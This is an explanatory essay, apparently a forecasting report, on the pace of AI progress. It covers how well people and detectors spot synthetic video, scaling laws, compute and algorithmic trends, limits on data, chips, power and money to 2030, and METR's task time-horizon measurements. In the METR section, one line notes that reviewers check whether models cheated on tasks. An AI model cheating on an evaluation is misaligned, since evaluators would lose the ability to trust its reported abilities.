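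*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a similar result from a far larger experiment. It used 17,850 clips of crisis events, about 90% of them from nine sources of generated video. Three people judged each clip "real", "generated" or "uncertain", and could look at 16 still frames from it. They were right in 60.3% of judgments on generated clips and 71.9% on real ones.

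The errors on real clips may matter more than they seem to. Suppose 5% of the clips circulating after an earthquake are generated. Among 1,000 clips, judges with these error rates would correctly label 30 of the 50 generated ones, but would also dismiss 217 of the 950 real ones as generated. Only about one in eight of the clips they called fake would be fake.

People's confidence that they can spot synthetic video is also an unreliable sign of whether they can. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 pairs of videos, each matching a clip from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney with a human-made clip on the same topic. It found that people who overestimated their ability to tell the two kinds apart were also more inclined to share the videos. This is an association, so overconfidence may not be the cause.

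All these experiments made fakes easier to spot than in ordinary life in some ways and harder in others. The participants knew that some items were fake and were looking for them, which a person scrolling through a phone usually isn't doing. But a person outside the laboratory can check who posted a clip and whether anyone else filmed the same event. Researchers also tend to choose good fakes. *Sure Enough to Share?* screened its clips for realism, so they were closer to what a demonstration would show than to a generator's typical output.

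#### Automatic detectors

A detector is a program trained on examples of real and synthetic material to tell the two apart. It can pick up traces that people cannot see or hear, but a new generator may leave different traces.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested leading free deepfake detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores were lower than on older benchmarks by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better, as did free ones after further training on the new material, but none matched the estimated accuracy of human forensic analysts.

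General-purpose AI models are not yet reliable detectors of synthetic video. *Video Reality Test* (2025) used close-up clips of people cutting and handling objects. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 56% of the time on clips from a version of Veo 3.1, compared with 81% for human experts. The experts did much better than the public did in the other experiments, so late-2025 video still contained visible faults for people who knew where to look.

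Developers can make detection easier by hiding a watermark in their systems' output, as Google does, but this only helps if the developer cooperates. gen-ai.news reports that at least one of the three best-rated video models in November 2026 had open weights, and anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

### The ceiling on "convincing"

Whether a clip is convincing depends on the viewer as well as the clip. In an evenly mixed test, the best accuracy that any judge can achieve is

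½ + D/2

where D measures how far the real and synthetic items differ *in ways that this judge can perceive*. It is 1 if they never look alike to the judge and 0 if the judge perceives no difference at all. An accuracy of 60% implies that D is at least 0.2. A detector that examines individual pixels can have a higher D than a person looking at the same clips.

As generators improve, D falls towards zero for human viewers and their accuracy falls towards 50%. Accuracy can drop below 50% for a while if people have mistaken ideas about what a fake looks like, as they did with faces, but they could then do better by reversing their answers. Once accuracy settles near 50%, better generators no longer change the result, so a chart of how often synthetic media fool people must flatten out whether or not AI keeps improving.

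Text reached this point in 2020, when people could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from human-written ones. That test judged style, so it could not measure the later progress towards long reports with real sources. Synthetic video and cloned voices can also be convincing without being accurate or sensible, so their rapid progress towards passing as real is weak evidence that AI will soon master tasks where being right matters.

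Developers also tune models directly to fool viewers. ByteDance had evaluators try to tell Seedance 2.0's clips from real ones, and used the results to adjust how the clips look. This is a reasonable way to improve the product, but it makes people's accuracy at spotting synthetic clips a worse measure of how well the model represents the physical world.

A good objection to this is that the ceiling depends on the length of the clip. People may only glance at a photograph of a face, but in a ten-minute scene they have time to notice that the curtains have changed colour. If each ten seconds of video has a 5% chance of containing a visible fault, 95% of ten-second clips will have no visible fault, but only about 5% of ten-minute scenes will. Synthetic video therefore has plenty of room to improve at longer lengths, and a forecaster could reasonably try to measure that improvement. But experiments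 so far have mostly used short clips, so there is no long record to extrapolate from.

The physics in synthetic video could also keep improving after viewers stop noticing. OpenAI hoped in 2024 that video models would become general simulators of the physical world. Most viewers would accept a Newton's cradle that ran slightly slow, but an engineer using a model to predict how a machine would move would need the right speeds. Improving these simulations is a real route to more capable AI, but progress has to be measured by physical accuracy rather than by what viewers notice.

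胡静婕 (2026), in *AI视频生成没有「终局」*, argues that developers competed almost entirely on resolution, length and realism for two years, but that this changed in the second half of 2026. People began making videos with general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which writes code that draws and animates each scene. One promotional video made this way cost $2. The results look less like film, but a customer who wants a different colour or a corrected figure can have a few lines of code changed instead of regenerating the whole shot and hoping it comes out right.

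In an experiment by the video maker Nate Herk, GPT-6 Astra made a finished YouTube video from one open-ended instruction. It researched a topic, wrote a script, had other tools produce a cloned voice and a digital presenter, and edited the result. Realism was a small part of the job compared with research, writing and using software. Progress on whole videos, and on the freelance video and audio projects in the Remote Labor Index, will therefore depend largely on how well agents handle long tasks.

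## What drives the improvement and how long it can continue

Developers have improved text, code and video models in much the same ways. They have used more compute for training, found better algorithms and data, added reinforcement learning, given models more time to reason, and written better software around them. Training compute has been tracked the longest and measured the best, and the other drivers partly depend on it.

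### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into training it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the average over many tokens.
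- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their training runs, along with E.

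Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Ten times as many parameters therefore divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and ten times as much data divides the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The team also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these losses for Chinchilla and for a model ten times larger in both respects:

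| | Chinchilla | Ten times the parameters and data |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| **Total loss** | **1.94** | **1.81** |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much compute. Its reducible loss, the part above E, is half as large. Chinchilla's uncertainty at each token is about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely options, and the larger model's is about the same as in a choice among six. Halving the reducible loss again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in compute. Developers have therefore had to increase training compute exponentially to keep improving models at a steady rate.

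The law also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger network and more training text. Earlier advice for a tenfold increase in compute was to use 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow equally. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same training compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

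In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants after reconstructing 240 of the data points from a chart and finding that the formula fitted them poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published values worse. The original constants implied an ideal of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones (E = 1.82, α = 0.35, β = 0.37) imply about 20, which is what Chinchilla used. They also put Chinchilla's reducible loss at 0.16 instead of 0.25, so there is less to gain from further scaling.

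Other checks have found smaller problems. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that errors of up to 15.2% in the stated model sizes hardly affected the main results. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a bias in another of the original fitting methods. The bias would waste about $1.4 million of compute on a run the size of Meta's Llama 3, but it doesn't change the general shape of the curve.

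### From lower loss to better skills

Knowing next year's loss isn't enough to predict what next year's model will be able to do. The loss is an average over every kind of text, so the same small fall could come from better arithmetic or from better guesses at football scores.

Skills can also appear much more suddenly than the loss falls. Suppose a problem has a 20-token answer and every token must be right. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time, independently, solves the problem 12% of the time. At 99% per token, it solves it 82% of the time. If every model still scores at chance on a benchmark, we can't tell from the scores when such a rise will begin.

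*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with identical losses can differ substantially in task performance. In machine translation, output quality can even get worse while the loss improves.

Average scores across many tasks are more predictable than scores on individual tasks. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on the HumanEval coding problems from training runs that used a thousandth of the compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), though performance on some individual problems did not improve steadily with scale. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a similar finding by Owen that compute predicted the combined score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not the scores on single tasks.

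Further training after the text-prediction stage makes the relationship tighter. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best scores models can reach after such training, given the compute spent on the first stage. Its estimates had a calibration error of about 2% on newer models.

However, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found these forecasts useful only when the small models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. At the recent growth rate of five times a year, the compute used by leading models grows a hundredfold in about three years. Scaling laws are therefore a reasonable basis for forecasting average scores two or three years ahead, but a poor one for predicting when a particular skill will arrive.

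### More training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs grow about 3.5 times a year, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Together, these account for the roughly fivefold growth in compute. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 850 times as many as Chinchilla's.

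Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of other factors. They analysed 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025, using each model's compute, release date and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Better techniques mattered much more for small models, and some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

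The 80–90% figure probably overstates the role of compute. Mertens and colleagues report that compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in roughly two years, whereas Epoch AI's trend implies about 25-fold. Mertens and colleagues start from Llama 2 70B, an open model that was well behind GPT-4 in 2023, so part of the growth they report comes from the choice of models. Their data also end just as reasoning models were becoming dominant. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Epoch AI's Anson Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

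### Better algorithms and data

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers often call this algorithmic progress and express it as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, matching the performance of a model that took 900 units of compute to train in 2024 would take 100 units in 2026.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at about 1.6× a year if model size and the amount of data stay fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that found the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7× a year (95% interval about 1.8× to 6.3×). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined the cheapest models to reach each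 level of ability between 2023 and 2025 and estimated 16× to 60× a year.

These studies measure different things. MIRI's figure includes improvements made after the first stage of training, and measures the resources a developer needs to match a level that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier because a new model can learn from an older one's output, which is called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. A model that goes beyond all the others has no such teacher, so MIRI's figure is a poor guide to how fast the frontier moves.

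Ho's best guess, covering all stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho calls the evidence shoddy because developers often don't disclose their compute and benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide long records.

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of this "algorithmic" progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, and now filter them heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want models to learn. Beren presents this as a judgment from experience, without detailed measurements. Ho finds the argument plausible because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, do not look different enough in design to explain a millionfold gain in efficiency.

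### Reinforcement learning, reasoning time and agent software

Reinforcement learning lets developers turn compute into training data. DeepSeek's R1 model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, but generated trillions of tokens in its attempts to solve the problems.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best measure of the combined effect of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Some of the difference may come from other changes over the same period, such as better data.

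Longer reasoning also improves a finished model's results. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart showing that each doubling of the model's thinking time added roughly the same number of points to its accuracy in competition mathematics. Developers can therefore choose between training a better model and letting a weaker one think for longer. Epoch AI estimates that using ten times more computing power for one can replace using about ten times more for the other. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

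Nobody has a reliable yearly rate of improvement for agent software. There are only comparisons before and after a change, such as giving GPT-4 Turbo tools, which raised its SWE-bench score nearly tenfold. Developers can give a model its first tools only once, so gains that large are unlikely to recur every year.

### How the drivers multiply

Researchers combine compute and efficiency into a quantity called effective compute. If a lab has five times as much compute and gets three times as much out of each operation, it can train a model that would previously have taken 15 times its old compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to a tenfold increase a year.

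Uncertainty about efficiency gains also compounds. Published estimates can support gains of 1.6×, 3× or 10× a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 8-fold, 15-fold or 50-fold a year, or about 4,000, 50,000 or 6 million times over four years.

The gains from real improvements also overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested several changes to language models one at a time. The separate efficiency gains multiplied to 21.7×, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9× more efficient.

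Effective compute doesn't fully account for reinforcement learning and agent software, although both also depend on the underlying model. If a model never solves a problem in a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning has no success to reward, but it can reward the successful attempts of a stronger model that solves the problem ten times. Epoch AI suggests that this is why the better reasoning researchers had expected for some time arrived only once models were large enough.

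#### Does algorithmic progress depend on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues challenge the way effective compute treats algorithmic progress as separate from growth in compute. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed modern improvements from a small model, those improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

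They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Ho reads the results as showing an advantage of 6.3× at 10¹⁵ operations and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer who trained with thirty times as much compute would therefore measure about four times the "algorithmic progress" without inventing anything new.

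The switch to transformers and the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues on balancing parameters and data together account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured logarithmically and extrapolated to the scale of 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had already found that the benefit of following this advice depends on scale. It cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of about 4 for one the size of Google's PaLM.

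If this is right, a slowdown in compute would be worse than it looks, because measured algorithmic progress would slow too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review that supports this view. The review found that the most important algorithmic advances have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

However, the conclusion extrapolates from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ operations to runs of about 10²³, a million times larger. The experiments also left out better data and reinforcement learning, which may be the main sources of recent progress. Ho concludes that data quality and scale both matter, and that better data more likely explains a year in which models improved without much more training compute. The dependence on scale is well supported for the transformer, but much less so for the improvements of 2025 and 2026.

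### The rising price of reasoning

Some researchers expect the easy gains from the newer drivers to run out. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is on the order of a million times less compute-efficient than pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model gets a correction for every token during pretraining, whereas an agent that writes 100,000 tokens to solve a problem may get only one score at the end.

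Developers could ignore this inefficiency while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training costs. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $1 million. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from $101 million to $110 million. Another tenfold increase raises it to $200 million, and a third to $1.1 billion. Ord estimates that labs had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs, and that they could not afford to do it again.

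According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs gave a similar warning in early 2025. They said they could keep up their rate of growth in reinforcement learning for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure.

If every doubling of reasoning time adds the same number of points to a model's score, each further point costs more than the last, and the developer or customer pays for the extra reasoning every time someone uses the model. Longer reasoning can also stop helping. Claude Fable 5.2 scored lower on FrontierCode at its highest effort setting than at the one below, even though the highest setting cost three times as much.

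One reply is that high prices don't last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put the latest yearly fall at 13-fold. If prices fell tenfold each year, a result that takes a hundred times the normal budget today would fit within that budget in two years. Expensive reasoning would then show what will soon be cheap, although falling prices don't make the next advance at the frontier any cheaper to discover.

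Developers can also make reinforcement learning less wasteful, for example by training on large programs with the dense rewards that Vetto describes.

Results so far also favour the optimists. The top score on Epoch AI's index was still rising at 14 points a year in November 2026, more than a year after Ord wrote. But the labs' own warning covers the period to early 2027, so it is too soon to dismiss. Progress could continue even if Ord's arithmetic is right, but once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget, which makes the supply of compute more important than before.

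### Whether the inputs can keep growing to 2030

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI in 2025, concluded that training compute could keep growing by four to five times a year until 2030. Training the largest models would then take about 10²⁹ operations, 1,000 times as many as for the leading models of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 3,000 times, mainly because it assumes fivefold annual growth, which multiplies to about 3,000 over five years, compared with about 1,000 for fourfold growth.

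#### Data

Epoch AI estimated that the world has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens of public human-written text, and that training datasets are growing 2.7 times a year. If that growth continues, developers could use up all of this text before 2030, and possibly before 2027. Under the scaling law, a bigger network cannot make up for a shortage of text indefinitely, because adding parameters doesn't reduce the part of the model's error that comes from limited data.

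Epoch AI nevertheless expected the supply of training data to last. Pictures, video and audio might add ten times as much material as text, though it is unclear how much they would teach a model about other subjects. Models can also generate training data. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or tens of trillions a year.

Training data generated by AI models is most useful for tasks where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Limits on data are therefore likely to make progress more uneven across tasks before they stop it.

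#### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training runs have therefore been growing about twice as fast as the supply of chips. This was possible because each run used only a small share of installed capacity, about 2.5% in 2025 according to *AI in 2030*. If that share doubles every year, it reaches 20% in 2028 and 80% in 2030. A single run is unlikely to get anywhere near 80%. Labs also need chips for experiments and customers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading labs.

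On these figures, growth in training compute has to slow towards the growth rate of chip supply around the end of the decade, unless chip production speeds up. Epoch AI considers such a speed-up unlikely without dramatic economic changes, because the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

#### Power and sites

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a two-month training run using all of Colossus 2 would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is six times as many as in the largest known run, but only a thirtieth of the 10²⁹ that *AI in 2030* projects.

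The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, one site could handle a training run of 10²⁹ operations by late 2029. But the largest future site that Epoch AI lists, Meta's Hyperion, should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, compared with about 6 million if the trend continued. This is only weak evidence that growth will slow, because another company may have bigger plans and developers can spread a run over several sites.

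Electricity and planning permission could slow it further. A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws roughly as much power as a million US homes, takes about two years to build and needs a grid connection. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. It also warns of delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency does not expect companies to build them all.

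Local opposition to data centres has grown too. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Developers can move to places where they are welcome, but a company that has already secured land, permits and a grid connection may lose years by starting again. Since the projection allows only about four more years, delays of one or two years matter a great deal.

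#### Money

*AI in 2030* called investment the largest uncertainty. It estimated that the cluster for a leading model in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, and argued that companies could justify this if their revenue continued to triple every year.

Spending has kept up so far. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If OpenAI's spending tripled every year until 2030, it would reach $4 trillion, about an eighth of the current US economy, so its growth will almost certainly slow before then.

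Companies increasingly have to borrow to pay for AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that labs also have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. They pay for idle chips if they buy too much, and their customers run into usage limits and outages if they buy too little, as Anthropic's did in the spring.

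In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. It traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind new data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had announced the project when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion for the chips alone. They accepted 5.75% interest on most of this because Broadcom, the chip supplier, promised to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. They wanted 8.5% on a smaller portion without that promise.

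The opposite view is that capital is the main bottleneck. The Information said so when it introduced a panel where executives from three companies that sell computing capacity discussed this view, and it cited an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. The three companies need a lot of capital themselves, so they have reason to stress the shortage.

Evidence from the autumn fits Epoch AI's conclusion less well. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion for two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

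In late November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). Under Anthropic's chip deal, for example, if demand for AI fell and Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose future sales and owe money on its guarantee at the same time.

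None of this has yet measurably reduced spending on compute. Contracts for the next year or two are already in place, and a drop in share prices affects new projects more than half-built ones, so it would affect training mainly from 2028 onwards. If spending on training stopped growing then, better chips alone would still raise compute by about 50% a year at the recent rate. A tenfold increase would take nearly six years, compared with about 17 months on the trend since 2020.

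## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

AI capabilities are harder to chart than compute and spending, which are fairly easy to chart, because benchmarks don't stay useful for long. HumanEval was useful for about three years and SWE-bench Verified for about eighteen months. There is no obvious way to combine scores from different benchmarks into one curve, since 90% on an easy test and 13% on a hard one are not on the same scale. METR addresses this by describing every task by how long it takes a person.

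### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer to run), takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. A computer marks every task.

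METR got most of these times by timing skilled professionals as they did the tasks. The professionals had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which treats every doubling as equal. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves.

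Each model then tries every task about eight times, working as an agent with tools. Each attempt passes or fails, and for tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is human performance. Reviewers also check whether the model cheated, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new results.

The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

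p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- t is the time the task takes a person.
- p(t) is the chance that the model completes it.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is ½.
- β is the slope, which controls how fast the chance of success falls each time the task gets twice as long.

A fitting program finds the h and β that best match the observed passes and failures. Suppose it finds h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. At that length, exp(−0.6x) equals ¼, where x is the number of times we halve the 60 minutes. So x = ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.3 halvings, and the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. The same model has a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 14% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

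The curve also gives this model a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

#### What a horizon means

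The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. Agents usually work several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

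METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task. A long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

The human times are for people who are new to the job. When Kwa and colleagues compared times on some fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so work that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about 27 to 96 minutes. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were worse than those predicted from the maintainers' times. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a new freelancer's day than to an experienced employee's.

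### From two seconds to a working week

In the 2025 paper, GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about two seconds and OpenAI's o3 about 110 minutes, so the horizon doubled nearly twelve times in a little over six years. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

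In January 2026 METR revised its estimates using a larger set of 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. METR did not retest the oldest models, but combining their old horizons with the new ones still gave a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since 2019.

Kinniment and colleagues published the next major update, which used longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal credits The Information for these figures.

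| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 days | 3.4× |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9× |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | Not given | 17× |
| November 2026 | Recent models, longer tasks | About 110 days | Not given | 10× |

The new figures fit the old ones reasonably well. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Reaching 40 hours from there takes 2.9 doublings, or ten and a half months at 3.6 months each. That gives a date of about October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra was in use by then.

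Some of the acceleration in the table comes from a change in the tasks. On the old set, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days. On the new set it was 131 days, partly because the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Only the tasks and the testing software had changed. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

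A fairer test of acceleration compares different periods on the same set of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 165 since 2023 and 109 since 2024. This suggests that progress sped up around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. There is less sign of further acceleration during 2026. The latest doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January, but the two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show a slowdown either.

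### Why the newest estimates are the least certain

A model's horizon is easiest to measure when a test has many hard tasks and the model passes only some of them. Suppose a test has 20 hard tasks, each eight hours long, and a model solves 12. With a slope of 0.6, a 60% success rate at eight hours implies a 50% horizon of about 13 hours. But a score of 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 39% and 81%, which puts the horizon between about 5 and 43 hours. With 100 such tasks and the same success rate, the range would shrink to about 8 to 21 hours.

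If the model solved all 20 tasks, the test would set no upper limit on its horizon. Horizons of 100 hours and 1,000 hours would both fit the results.

Testing an AI system eight times on one task gives much less information about the length of tasks it can complete than testing it once on each of eight tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

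METR's own intervals follow this pattern. In January, it estimated 121 minutes for o3, with an interval of 74 to 201 minutes, and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end for Opus 4.5 had been 4.4 times the estimate on the old tasks, and fell to 2.3 times after METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The interval widened again with Opus 4.6, to between 5.3 and 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

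Cotra points out that human times are also less reliable for long tasks, because METR more often has to estimate them. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January set, and Faisal reports that the human times in the November set are mostly estimates too. Paying several engineers to spend a week on each of a hundred tasks would be very expensive.

The doubling time is known much more precisely than any single model's horizon. If the test happens to contain unusually easy eight-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, which moves the trend line up without making it steeper. This is why the seven-month doubling time was uncertain by only about 19% either way, while many individual horizons were uncertain by a factor of two.

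### How much depends on the fitted curve

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that it counted all those failures as successes and fitted the curve again. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

The reason is that one slope has to describe both ends of the curve. A few failures on easy tasks make the slope shallower, so the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and shortened the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

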